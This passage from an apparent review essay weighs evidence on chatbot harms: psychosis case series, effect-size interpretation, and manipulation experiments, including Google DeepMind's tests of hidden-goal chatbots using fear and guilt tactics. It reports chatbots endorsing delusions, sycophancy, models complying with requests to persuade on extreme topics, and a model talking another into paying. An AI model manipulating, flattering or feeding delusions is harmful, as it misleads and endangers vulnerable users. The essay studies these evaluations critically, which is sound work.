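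*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers classified 28 of 215,712 mental-health patients (0.013%) as having psychosis that a chatbot had made worse. The chatbot was an amplifier in 18 of these cases and a catalyst in only 3.

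Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI harmlessly. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), co-investigator Julia Sheffield suggests that people in early psychosis are especially vulnerable because they are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That is plausible, but the difference may also arise because doctors ask more questions about recent behaviour when a patient first becomes ill.

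Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, although they write that it "converges with" it. Theirs is the share of patients in whose notes doctors recorded a problem over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of users an automatic system flags in a single week. They also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with the 16 or so we would expect if cases had been spread evenly over the study period. The excess doesn't show that GPT-4o was worse than earlier models, because by then far more people were using chatbots and doctors had heard of the problem.

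### Is the evidence alarming or reassuring?

Psychiatrists disagree about how to interpret these cases. Østergaard thinks the evidence is already enough to conclude that letting companies judge the safety of their own products is "simply too risky". He told Healthcare in Europe that his study had found only "the tip of the iceberg" because many cases are never recorded in the notes. However, he also attributes part of the increase over time to greater awareness among staff. Torous, who specialises in psychosis, expected a surge of patients after reading the news reports, but did not see one.

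Clinicians' impressions can't settle the matter. The Vanderbilt team began its search after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report in which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described mostly negative experiences. These clinicians may not be representative, because those who have seen a striking case have more reason to talk to a reporter.

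A trial of a few hundred people is too small to detect a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the absence of psychotic episodes in such a trial isn't reassuring. Case counts can't establish that chatbots caused harm unless we know how many cases to expect without them. The logs leave little doubt that chatbots have sometimes endorsed delusions and responded dangerously to people in crisis, but we don't know whether chatbots have increased the number of people who become psychotic or die by suicide.

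Some readers treat the counts as proof. The Danish team stated that its findings were not evidence of a causal effect, but Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, writes that chatbot use "caused harm" in the 38 cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that using chatbots "has directly led to" worsening illness and suicides.

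### What can replace a trial of harm?

Researchers can't ethically give vulnerable people a chatbot that they think will feed delusions. If a participant in any trial becomes suicidal, staff have to step in, as they did in the Therabot trial, and this may prevent the outcome the researchers need to count. Medicine has other ways to study rare side effects, but researchers had applied only some of them to chatbots by late 2026.

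| Method | Carried out by late 2026? | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports of harm | Yes, by a support group | 185 usable reports, but no rate |
| Searching hospital records | Yes, in Denmark and Tennessee | 38 and 28 patients, without a comparison with non-users |
| Case-control study | Apparently not | |
| Cohort study linking health records to usage logs | Apparently not | |
| Testing safeguards | Yes, but mostly on chatbots' replies | Better replies, with unknown effects on users |
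| Staggered product changes, compared on health outcomes | Apparently not | |

**Adverse-event reporting.** Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* compares the present situation with thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Case reports of the harm came before formal studies, and the disaster led to modern systems for monitoring drug safety. These systems collect reports from doctors and patients and flag unusual patterns for researchers to investigate by other means. Chatbots have no equivalent, and Reiter notes that nobody has to report incidents. Medical-device monitoring would cover only part of the problem. American regulators treat psychotherapy chatbots as devices, but not wellness or entertainment apps, according to *Worst Pills, Best Pills* (2026), published by the campaign group Public Citizen. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports with independent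 researchers, including reports of borderline cases that did not end in harm.

Case-control studies start with people who have just had a first psychotic episode and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who haven't. They need far fewer participants than trials do. If 30% of people without psychosis are heavy users, and heavy use doubles the odds of psychosis, about 46% of the patients will have been heavy users. Detecting that difference would take around 140 people in each group, while a trial would need 235,000 per group to detect a doubled risk.

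The main difficulty is working out whether heavy chatbot use or psychosis came first. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep less, avoid friends and start talking to a chatbot at night, so heavy use could be a symptom. Researchers would need dated chat logs from before the first signs of illness, because patients and relatives may misremember the order of events. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* can't establish that order because it surveyed participants only once.

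Researchers could instead run a cohort study, following a large number of people and linking their chat logs, with permission, to their health records. They could then compare how often heavy users, light users and non-users become ill, adjusting for earlier diagnoses. Existing studies lack both this comparison and the population totals needed to calculate rates. But researchers would have to get the logs from companies and the diagnoses from hospitals, and heavy users would still differ from other people in ways the records don't capture.

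Researchers can ethically randomise a safeguard they expect to help, provided that everyone keeps the existing protection. So far, most tests of safeguards have examined only what chatbots write. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o in these conversations, although they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time in such reviews. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes newer tests in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

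Improving a chatbot's replies to users in crisis may not improve what happens to them. A person who gets a hotline number may call it, ignore it, or stop confiding in the chatbot. A company could test a new safeguard by giving it to a random group of users and measuring whether they seek help. If 5% of users in apparent crisis normally open a link to a helpline and the new version raises that to 6%, about 8,200 people per group would be enough to detect the change. The two groups together would be less than 2% of the users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning in a single week. Deaths would still be too rare to compare in a trial of this size.

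**Staggered product changes.** Giving a new model to randomly chosen users or regions first could reveal rare harm as well as small shifts in opinion. If hospital admissions for psychosis then rose only where people had the new model, that would be strong evidence that the model caused the increase. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT's release would provide much weaker evidence, because other things have changed too. In Ontario, the incidence of psychotic disorders among adolescents and young adults rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023, according to *Psychosis Soars in Younger Generations*, and most of that period was before ChatGPT existed.

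Two groups of 235,000 people each would make up only about 0.06% of 800 million weekly users. But the company would have to find out which participants became ill, and it can't reliably do that from their chats alone.

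## How large must an effect be to matter?

Suppose a trial established beyond reasonable doubt that using a chatbot makes people 0.10 standard deviations lonelier, about the size of the difference in the deactivation experiment. A company or a government would still have to decide whether to act. Many papers call such an effect "small", which doesn't help with that decision.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, report that he offered these labels reluctantly, for researchers who had no better basis for planning a study, and later told friends he regretted it. They object that calling an effect "small" is meaningless without saying what it is small compared with, or for what purpose.

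One way to judge an effect's size is to compare it with effects people already know. Antihistamines have an effect of about d = 0.22 on a runny nose, and drugs like ibuprofen have an effect of about d = 0.28 on pain. An effect of d = 0.10 is a little under half as large as that of antihistamines. Such comparisons also help spot effects that are too large to believe. In the original priming experiments by Bargh, Chen and Burrows, reading a few words about old age was about as strongly related to walking speed as height is to weight.

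But a comparison can't show whether an effect is worth acting on. Taking aspirin after a heart attack has a d of only about 0.06, yet it prevented 85 further attacks in a sample of 10,845 people and costs very little. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, warn against using aspirin to defend every small effect. They borrow Christopher Ferguson's analogy of a bulletproof vest, which greatly helps people who get shot but has very little average benefit if we include the millions who never do. Psychologists usually test treatments on people they expect to benefit, so a small average effect is harder to attribute to including people who didn't need the treatment. Many chatbot trials are closer to the aspirin case, though, because they recruit ordinary users who are mostly at little risk.

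### What a d of 0.10 means in people

If d is 0.10, a randomly chosen person from the group with the chatbot is lonelier than a randomly chosen person from the group without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot has no effect. (The formula is Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of the standard normal distribution below a given point.) People would not notice a difference this small among their friends.

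The same effect looks more serious if we count the people above a cut-off. Suppose 10% of people score above the cut-off for severe loneliness. If everyone's score rises by 0.10 standard deviations, 11.9% will score above it, an increase of nearly 19,000 people per million users. Both descriptions are correct. The second sounds worse partly because it counts people who moved from just below the cut-off to just above it as new cases, although their scores rose no more than anyone else's.

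That count assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, that everyone shifts by the same amount, and that the shift lasts. Without those assumptions, the total can be quite different:

| What happens to scores | Share above the line |
|---|---|
| No effect | 10.0% |
| Everyone rises by 0.10 | 11.9% |
| Everyone rises by 0.10, but scores are heavily skewed | 11.1% |
| A random 10% rise by 1.0 and the rest don't change | 12.9% |
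| A random half rise by 0.6 and the rest fall by 0.4 | 14.7% |
| Only people below average rise, by 0.2 | 10.0% |
| Everyone rises by 0.10, but half of that wears off | 10.9% |

(The skewed row uses an exponential distribution, and the others start from a normal one.)

On many symptom questionnaires, most people score near zero, so fewer people are just below the line than a normal curve would suggest. The number who cross it can also be larger or smaller if the effect varies from person to person. Funder and Ozer cite a similar point by the statistician Andrew Gelman, that a programme that raised students' grades by an average of 0.1 points could have raised the grades of 10% of students by a full point and done nothing for the rest.

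Duration matters just as much. If 19,000 people are above the severe-loneliness line for a year, the total is 19,000 person-years, but if the effect disappears after two weeks, it is only about 720.

Researchers don't have to guess the shape of the distribution if they report how many people in each group crossed the threshold. This requires a larger trial, because recording only whether each person crossed it discards information. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11.9% takes about 4,400 people per group, while detecting the corresponding shift in average scores takes about 1,600.

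### Do small effects add up?

Funder and Ozer argue that small effects can accumulate over time and across people, so researchers shouldn't dismiss them. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow also defend them in *Small Effects* (2022). Funder and Ozer's main example comes from the psychologist Robert Abelson, who calculated in 1985 that a professional baseball player's skill has a correlation of only 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat. Players bat about 550 times in a season. If skill stays constant and luck is independent each time, skill's correlation with the season's results is about 0.80.

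The same could be true of a chatbot that someone talks to every day, but it depends heavily on the conditions. Suppose that each daily chat lowers that day's mood by 0.10 standard deviations, and researchers compare people's average mood over 30 days:

| Conditions | d for average mood |
|---|---|
| Each day's mood is independent, and the effect is constant | 0.10 × √30 = 0.55 |
| Half of the variation in mood is lasting differences between people | 0.10 / √(0.5 + 0.5/30) = 0.14 |
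| The same, but the effect also shrinks by 10% a day | 0.032 / 0.72 = 0.04 |

In all three rows, the chat lowers each person's mood by at most 0.10 on any day. Averaging across days removes the day-to-day noise, so the same difference looks larger relative to the remaining variation. In baseball, hits add up to runs and runs to wins, but thirty slightly gloomier days may have no larger consequence unless they also lead to someone losing a friendship or a job.

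*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* argues that Abelson's assumptions are unlikely to hold in psychology and that small departures from them make a large difference even if people never get used to the treatment. A long-term effect can also be smaller than the immediate one.

Anvari, Kievit and colleagues argue in *Not all effects are indispensable* that anyone who claims an effect will grow should explain how, and why nothing will counteract it, in terms that others can test. Effects can spread between people, as when messages encouraging Facebook users to vote also changed whether their close friends voted. But people get used to things, resist attempts to change them, and return to their usual level of well-being. Anvari and colleagues found that 31 of the first 48 papers to cite *Small Effects* did so to justify the importance of an effect, and that none of the 48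 considered arguments against it.

Funder and Ozer accept that some effects fade, so the two sides mostly disagree about who has to provide the evidence. For policy, whoever claims that an effect accumulates should provide it, because short-term gains have often failed to last. Straight Talk on Evidence (2019) gives examples of early gains that faded in job training, opioid treatment and college programmes, along with two that lasted. The chatbot studies so far don't show accumulation either. The benefit of a companion chat had worn off by the next day, and covert arguments did not become more persuasive over eight weeks, though neither study was a good test of a slow build-up.

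### The precedent: teenagers and screens

Researchers have argued about the same problem for years in the debate over social media. Amy Orben's *Improving Transparency*, a version of a study she published with Andrew Przybylski in 2019, analysed three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Orben ran every analysis she considered defensible instead of choosing one. Adolescents who used more digital technology had lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation. She concluded that the effects were "probably too small to warrant policy change". Scientific American reports that bullying and smoking marijuana had much stronger negative associations with well-being.

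"0.4% of the variation" makes the link sound smaller than it is, because it is the square of a correlation of about 0.06 (equivalent to a d of about 0.13). Funder and Ozer consider this squaring actively misleading. By the same measure, a baseball player's skill explains only 0.3% of the variation in the outcome of a single turn at bat. The comparison with bullying is more informative, but it isn't enough to decide policy either, because a government also needs to know what it can change and at what cost. All of these figures are correlations, so they may not reflect effects of technology at all.

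Critics dispute the figure itself. The psychologist Jean Twenge writes that the link was small when parents rated their children's mental health but much bigger when teenagers rated their own. She quotes researchers who consider 1.88 times the odds of thinking about suicide "definitely practically relevant". If 10% of the comparison group had such thoughts, about 17% of the other group would. That odds ratio is equivalent to a d of roughly 0.35, so the two sides are describing different numbers, which they got by choosing different measures. Chatbot researchers can make the same choice without noticing it, because "AI use" combines getting help with a spreadsheet and confiding in a companion chatbot, much as "technology use" combined television and Instagram.

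Jonathan Haidt makes another objection on his blog, After Babel. If social media changes how a whole generation spends its time, it may also harm teenagers who never use it, and a comparison of users with non-users would miss that harm. A girl might be worse off if she alone quit Instagram, but better off if everyone did. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media harms adolescents on a scale large enough to change whole populations, and they cite seven lines of evidence for harm, including experiments in which people cut down. The argument about a whole generation could also apply to chatbots if people call their friends less because they have an AI to talk to. But it only gives a reason why individual comparisons might understate the harm, and can't establish how large the harm is.

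Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) reject a claim that they understated recent harm by combining data from different years. The Wellbeing Research Centre (2026) reports that young people who use social media for less than an hour a day have higher well-being than those who don't use it. If that pattern is causal, a single average effect describes neither light nor heavy users well.

### Too small to matter, or too uncertain to tell?

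Researchers can avoid part of this argument if, before they see the data, they choose a smallest effect of interest, the size below which an effect would not change a decision. Primbs and colleagues suggest judging effects against their costs or against what other treatments achieve. Researchers can also use the smallest change that people notice in themselves. That works well for therapy, which should make patients feel better, but less well for political persuasion, where a shift that nobody notices could still decide a close election.

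An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out an effect that large. Researchers set a limit on each side of zero, such as −0.10 and +0.10, and test whether the effect is above the lower limit and below the upper one. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the effect is too small to matter by the standard they chose. Both tests are significant when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

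Two trials with the same estimate can lead to opposite conclusions:

| People per group | Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Significant but negligible |
| 200 | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 | −0.11 to 0.21 | Not significant but not excluded |

The larger trial rules out an effect big enough to matter, while the smaller one is consistent with an effect twice the limit. A journalist might nevertheless report the larger trial as a discovery and the smaller one as a finding of no effect.

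If the true effect is zero, a trial needs about 1,700 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that it lies within ±0.10. The Replika trial, with about 78 per group, was far too small for that. The deactivation experiment's 90% interval runs from about 0.025 to 0.17, so there probably is an effect, but it could be above or below 0.10.

Small effects need better designs as well as larger samples. Funder and Ozer point out that a small effect is more likely than a large one to come entirely from a flaw in the study. In de Quidt and colleagues' tests, one-sentence hints in opposite directions moved answers apart by 0.13 standard deviations, which is more than the effect at issue here.

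### Weighing the benefit against the cost

A workable rule is to act when

probability that the effect is real × size × duration × number of people × value per unit > cost of acting

The size of the effect should be the change the measure would cause, after allowing for the fact that small studies tend to exaggerate effects. The number of people should include only those the measure would reach and affect. The value per unit is a moral judgement that experiments cannot determine.

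Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chatbot makes its 10 million users 0.10 standard deviations lonelier for as long as they use it. The company could add an optional reminder to contact a friend, which would remove a tenth of the harm. The reminder would cost $6 million a year, including the dollar value of users' annoyance, and the company could withdraw it at any time. Alternatively, the government could ban the chatbot. Early data from Australia's social media ban show that children are finding ways around it (PhillyVoice, *Can social media bans protect young people's mental health?*, 2026). So suppose that only 4 million users would stop using the chatbot, each losing help worth $200 a year.

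| | Reminder | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the effect is real | 50% | 50% |
| Reduction in loneliness, if real | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Duration | 1 year | 1 year |
| People affected | 10 million | 4 million |
| Value of one standard deviation for one person for a year | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected benefit | $50 million | $200 million |
| Cost | $6 million | $800 million |

(All of these figures are invented.)

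The reminder is worth adding but the ban isn't, even though the ban does four times as much good. The ban would be worthwhile if the value in the fifth row were above $4,000, so people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether to adopt it. If Haidt's argument applies to chatbots, the ban might also do more good than the table shows, because millions of people would stop using them at the same time.

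Solving the rule for effect size gives the smallest effect of interest for each decision. The ban would need to reduce loneliness by 0.40 standard deviations, and the reminder by only 0.0012. Detecting an effect of 0.0012 would take about 11 million people per group, which is not feasible. It is therefore unreasonable to demand proof of benefit before adopting a measure that is cheap and easy to withdraw, provided there is good reason to think it helps more than it harms. The company could also give the reminder to randomly chosen users and drop it if they end up worse off.

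Under this rule, a large population helps the case for acting only when much of the cost is fixed, as with writing a new safeguard once for everyone. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes a common argument, made by the research group HLI, that an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which many scholars would call trivial, could do substantial harm across millions or billions of young users. This is true, but a ban's costs also grow with the number of users. Doubling the number of people in the ban's column would double both its benefit and its cost, so the ban would still fail.

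An average can't represent a rare and severe harm, so a decision-maker needs to estimate that separately and add it to the total.

### A large change can be an improvement

The rule assumes we know which direction is better. That is reasonable for loneliness but not for opinions. If a chatbot lowers belief in a false conspiracy theory by 20%, the effect is large and most people would welcome it. But if a chatbot shifts support for a tax by the same amount, it may have informed its users or misled them, and we can't tell which from the size of the shift.

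*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to judge whether chatbots' influence on opinions is benign without deciding which opinions are correct. It compares that influence with the effect of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers again. If chatbots move opinions in the same direction as the polls do, the paper treats this as initial evidence that the influence is benign.

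They asked 4,088 Americans about 65 policy proposals from four such polls, held between 2019 and 2023. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with one of six AI models, which had only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners. The rest chatted about travel. The discussions lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44% of those who discussed the proposals said their views had changed.

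Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chats too. This association was significant both for political questions (p = 0.02) and for questions about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01). The researchers found no such association in the travel group, but that group was only a third as large, so its averages were noisier. A direct test of the difference between this association and the travel group's would be more convincing. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

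After deliberation in the polls, opinions on the political questions were closer together, with the standard deviation falling by 0.13 points on a 0–10 scale. After the chats, it rose by 0.11. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change significantly after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, since a chatbot may agree with users where a political opponent would not. They didn't test this, and the rise in spread was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07).

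Using deliberative polls as the standard is also open to objections, several of which Hewitt and colleagues raise. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, so the process can't be completely unbiased. The ideal behind deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were American. The polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and half of the 12 topics they used concerned chatbots, which have changed a great deal since 2023.

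A chatbot can also match the polls by flattering or misleading people into the same conclusion, or differ from them because it knows a relevant fact that the briefing materials left out. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise companies not to train models to match the polls, and to investigate each large difference individually. An overall correlation could easily hide the differences that matter most. A chatbot that agreed with the polls on 64 proposals but steered users towards its maker's interests on the 65th would still get a good score.

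## Which designs should move policy, and what do present rules rest on?

The European Union bans some kinds of manipulation by AI, Google DeepMind tests its models against a manipulation threshold, and New York and California require companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. The evidence behind these rules ranges from experiments with 10,101 people to almost none.

### What would prove manipulation under European law?

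Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use "manipulative or deceptive techniques" to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies if the impairment leads someone to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, even if it didn't intend the harm. As of mid-2026, Tappin knew of no major enforcement case.

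An experiment offered as evidence in such a case would have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique, not just a good argument, and that people understood their choice less well as a result. Researchers could check that understanding with factual questions about the options. The experiment would also have to show that the technique led more people to make the decision, and that the decision seriously harmed them. No ethics committee would let researchers cause serious harm, so at best an experiment can show that a technique changes small decisions of a kind that would be harmful if the stakes were higher.

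Tappin found no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. The word could mean no AI, a different version of the same AI, or the other information or companionship a person could have turned to. Because the Act bans a technique, the most natural baseline is the same chatbot pursuing the same goal honestly. If regulators compared a manipulative chatbot with no chatbot, they would count the effect of its good arguments as manipulation too. That comparison could still be reasonable if a company had built the chatbot only to deceive people, since no honest version would have existed.

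### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

The best data for comparing these baselines come from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 by rating a policy, dividing an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or saying which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another talked to a chatbot that had the same kind of hidden goal but was given no such tactics and was instructed not to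 deceive. The third group turned over on-screen cards that also argued for one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again.

The researchers also measured whether people would act. Participants in the policy experiments could sign a petition and donate some of their bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group. Finance participants could invest a further bonus of $1, and health participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, but participants did not learn this until the end.

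| Outcome | Topic | AI with manipulative tactics | AI with a goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Strengthened their view | Public policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Finance | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| | Health | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Committed money | Public policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| | Finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
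| | Health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

("Switched sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards. "Strengthened" covers the rest, and means moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.)

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make effects sound larger than they are. The odds of switching sides are the number of people who switched divided by the number who didn't. In finance, those odds were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the cards. That corresponds to a rise from 35% to 65% in the share of people who switched, which is less than double.

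Both chatbots changed opinions about policy and finance significantly more than the cards did. The effects on what people did with their money were smaller, and only those in finance were statistically significant. In finance, the researchers counted people who invested their bonus in whatever strategy they had settled on, so the chat may have made people more confident in their choice without making them more likely to follow the AI's advice.

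The choice of baseline would matter a great deal in a case under Article 5, because a company and a regulator could each find support in the same table. The share of people who switched funds was 30 percentage points higher with the manipulative AI than with the cards, but 3 points higher than with the AI that had only a goal, with an interval from about −3 to 9. In health, the manipulative AI's advantage was larger over the other AI (14 points) than over the cards (9 points).

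Both chatbots hid their goals, so neither is quite the honest baseline that the law requires. In the British experiment with warning labels, telling people the chatbot's goal beforehand halved its effect. Hiding the goal may therefore matter more than the tactics that DeepMind counted, but we can't tell from DeepMind's study because no group in it talked to an AI that was open about its goal.

### More manipulation, but not much more success

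The researchers used another AI to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of messages from the AI instructed to use them, and in 8.8% of messages from the AI given only a goal. Yet the AI instructed to use the tactics did no better than the other on any policy outcome. Across all three topics, it did significantly better on 3 of 12 outcomes.

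In the DeepMind study, people were less likely to change their opinion in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change it where the AI blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. These are correlations, so the AI may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. By contrast, *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, and that some of these effects were still present a week later. The DeepMind study had no follow-up.

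This weak link is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate manipulation by counting tactics, which is much cheaper than running experiments on people. But Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their reasoning. A regulator could ban some tactics for that reason without any evidence that they work, just as a lie in an advertisement can be illegal even if nobody believes it.

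Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, they were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their views. But these comparisons combined all three groups, including people who only read the cards, so they show that people in India answered differently overall, not that the AI had a different effect on them. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results about AI manipulation may not carry over from one country to another, but to test whether the AI's effect differs, they would have to compare the gap between the chatbot and card groups in each country.

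The comparison between topics has a similar weakness. DeepMind's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes the AI as least effective on health. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, which may reflect its built-in caution about medical topics.

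Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their online study was far from ordinary life and caused no real harm. They tested only text and did not cover companionship, romance, vulnerable people or effects on whole groups. King adds that the behaviour they observed doesn't necessarily predict what happens in the real world.

### From an odds ratio to a release decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold that this research is meant to inform. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at a severe scale. Unlike the EU's Act, the framework specifies a baseline, a world without generative AI, so the cards are a sensible comparison. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It also sets lower "alert thresholds" that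 trigger a closer assessment.

Google DeepMind had already used a smaller version of the experiment to help decide whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in Britain, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot. Gemini 3 Pro changed opinions and behaviour more than cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold.

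The lack of a significant difference between the models is weak reassurance. Even with 421 people per model, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 percentage points or more in how many people changed their minds. A company could release several models in a row, each slightly more persuasive than the last, without finding a significant increase. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but outsiders need to know its value. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the largest odds ratio for a change of belief was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and this did not reach the alert threshold. A month later, Akbulut and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 4.8 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance. Because the card doesn't give the threshold's value, readers can't tell whether this result reaches it.

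An odds ratio can't establish severe harm by itself, because the experiment doesn't measure reach, duration or consequences, so the final decision depends on the judgement of people inside the company. Even if a model reached the main threshold, the company could still release it after deciding that its safeguards had made the remaining risk acceptable. That decision depends partly on whether rival models are already as capable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post on the Frontier Risk blog, welcomes the latest update but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

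### Other companies' rules

By contrast, OpenAI has dropped persuasion, which the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* included. The 2025 version tracks three other kinds of dangerous capability. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that covering persuasion had been one of the framework's strengths and that other companies' frameworks did not cover it.

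Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since revised, set no threshold for persuasion because the company considered the capability too poorly understood. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities that the company assesses.

A threshold for how strongly a model affects people doesn't ensure that the model refuses harmful requests. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a study by the research group FAR.AI, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of plainly harmful things, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all such requests, including ones about mass murder. Google, which makes Gemini, was the company with a manipulation threshold. FAR.AI measured only what the models attempted, not whether they would have persuaded anyone, but a company can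 fix this kind of failure without waiting for a trial on people.

### Reminders that a companion isn't human

Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a reminder every three hours for users known to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Adults in California must get a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

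Lawmakers presumably expect people to become less attached to a chatbot if they are reminded that it isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. Studies have repeatedly found that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in it because a machine won't judge them or tell their classmates, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment. A reminder could therefore have no effect or even strengthen the attachment.

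The researchers also think that reminders could hurt isolated people. Someone who feels that a chatbot is their only support may feel more alone when told that nobody is there. They warn that, in the worst case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person who died had expressed in their last message. They would keep reminders but argue that the timing and wording need research, and that a reminder is probably less risky in a conversation about something unemotional.

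The first part of this argument is better supported than the second. In the British labelling experiment, a prominent label made no clear difference to persuasion, although the experiment tested a single political chat, not a relationship. The claim that reminders cause distress is a plausible inference from interviews and individual cases. The article reports no trial of reminders, so the evidence that they harm people is no stronger than the evidence that they help.

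Because the laws set a three-hour interval between reminders, ordinary users like those in the trial by Fang and colleagues, who all averaged less than half an hour a day, would rarely if ever see a repeated one. The repeated reminders would mostly reach very heavy users, the group researchers know least about.

A company could test reminders fairly easily. Where the law requires them, it could randomly vary the wording, for example by comparing a bare statement that the chatbot is a machine with one that also suggests contacting a friend. Where it doesn't, the company could include a group that gets no reminders. The researchers should report results separately for isolated users. Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations among them would take about 1,600 isolated users per group. If one user in ten is isolated, each group would need about 16,000 users in total, which is a small test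 for a popular app.

### Can simulated users replace people?

Companies test models far more often than they can recruit thousands of participants, so they also use one AI to play the user. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to talk another into giving it money. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tried the same task on people. In its comparison group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay, whereas OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o succeeded in up to 57% of attempts on another AI.

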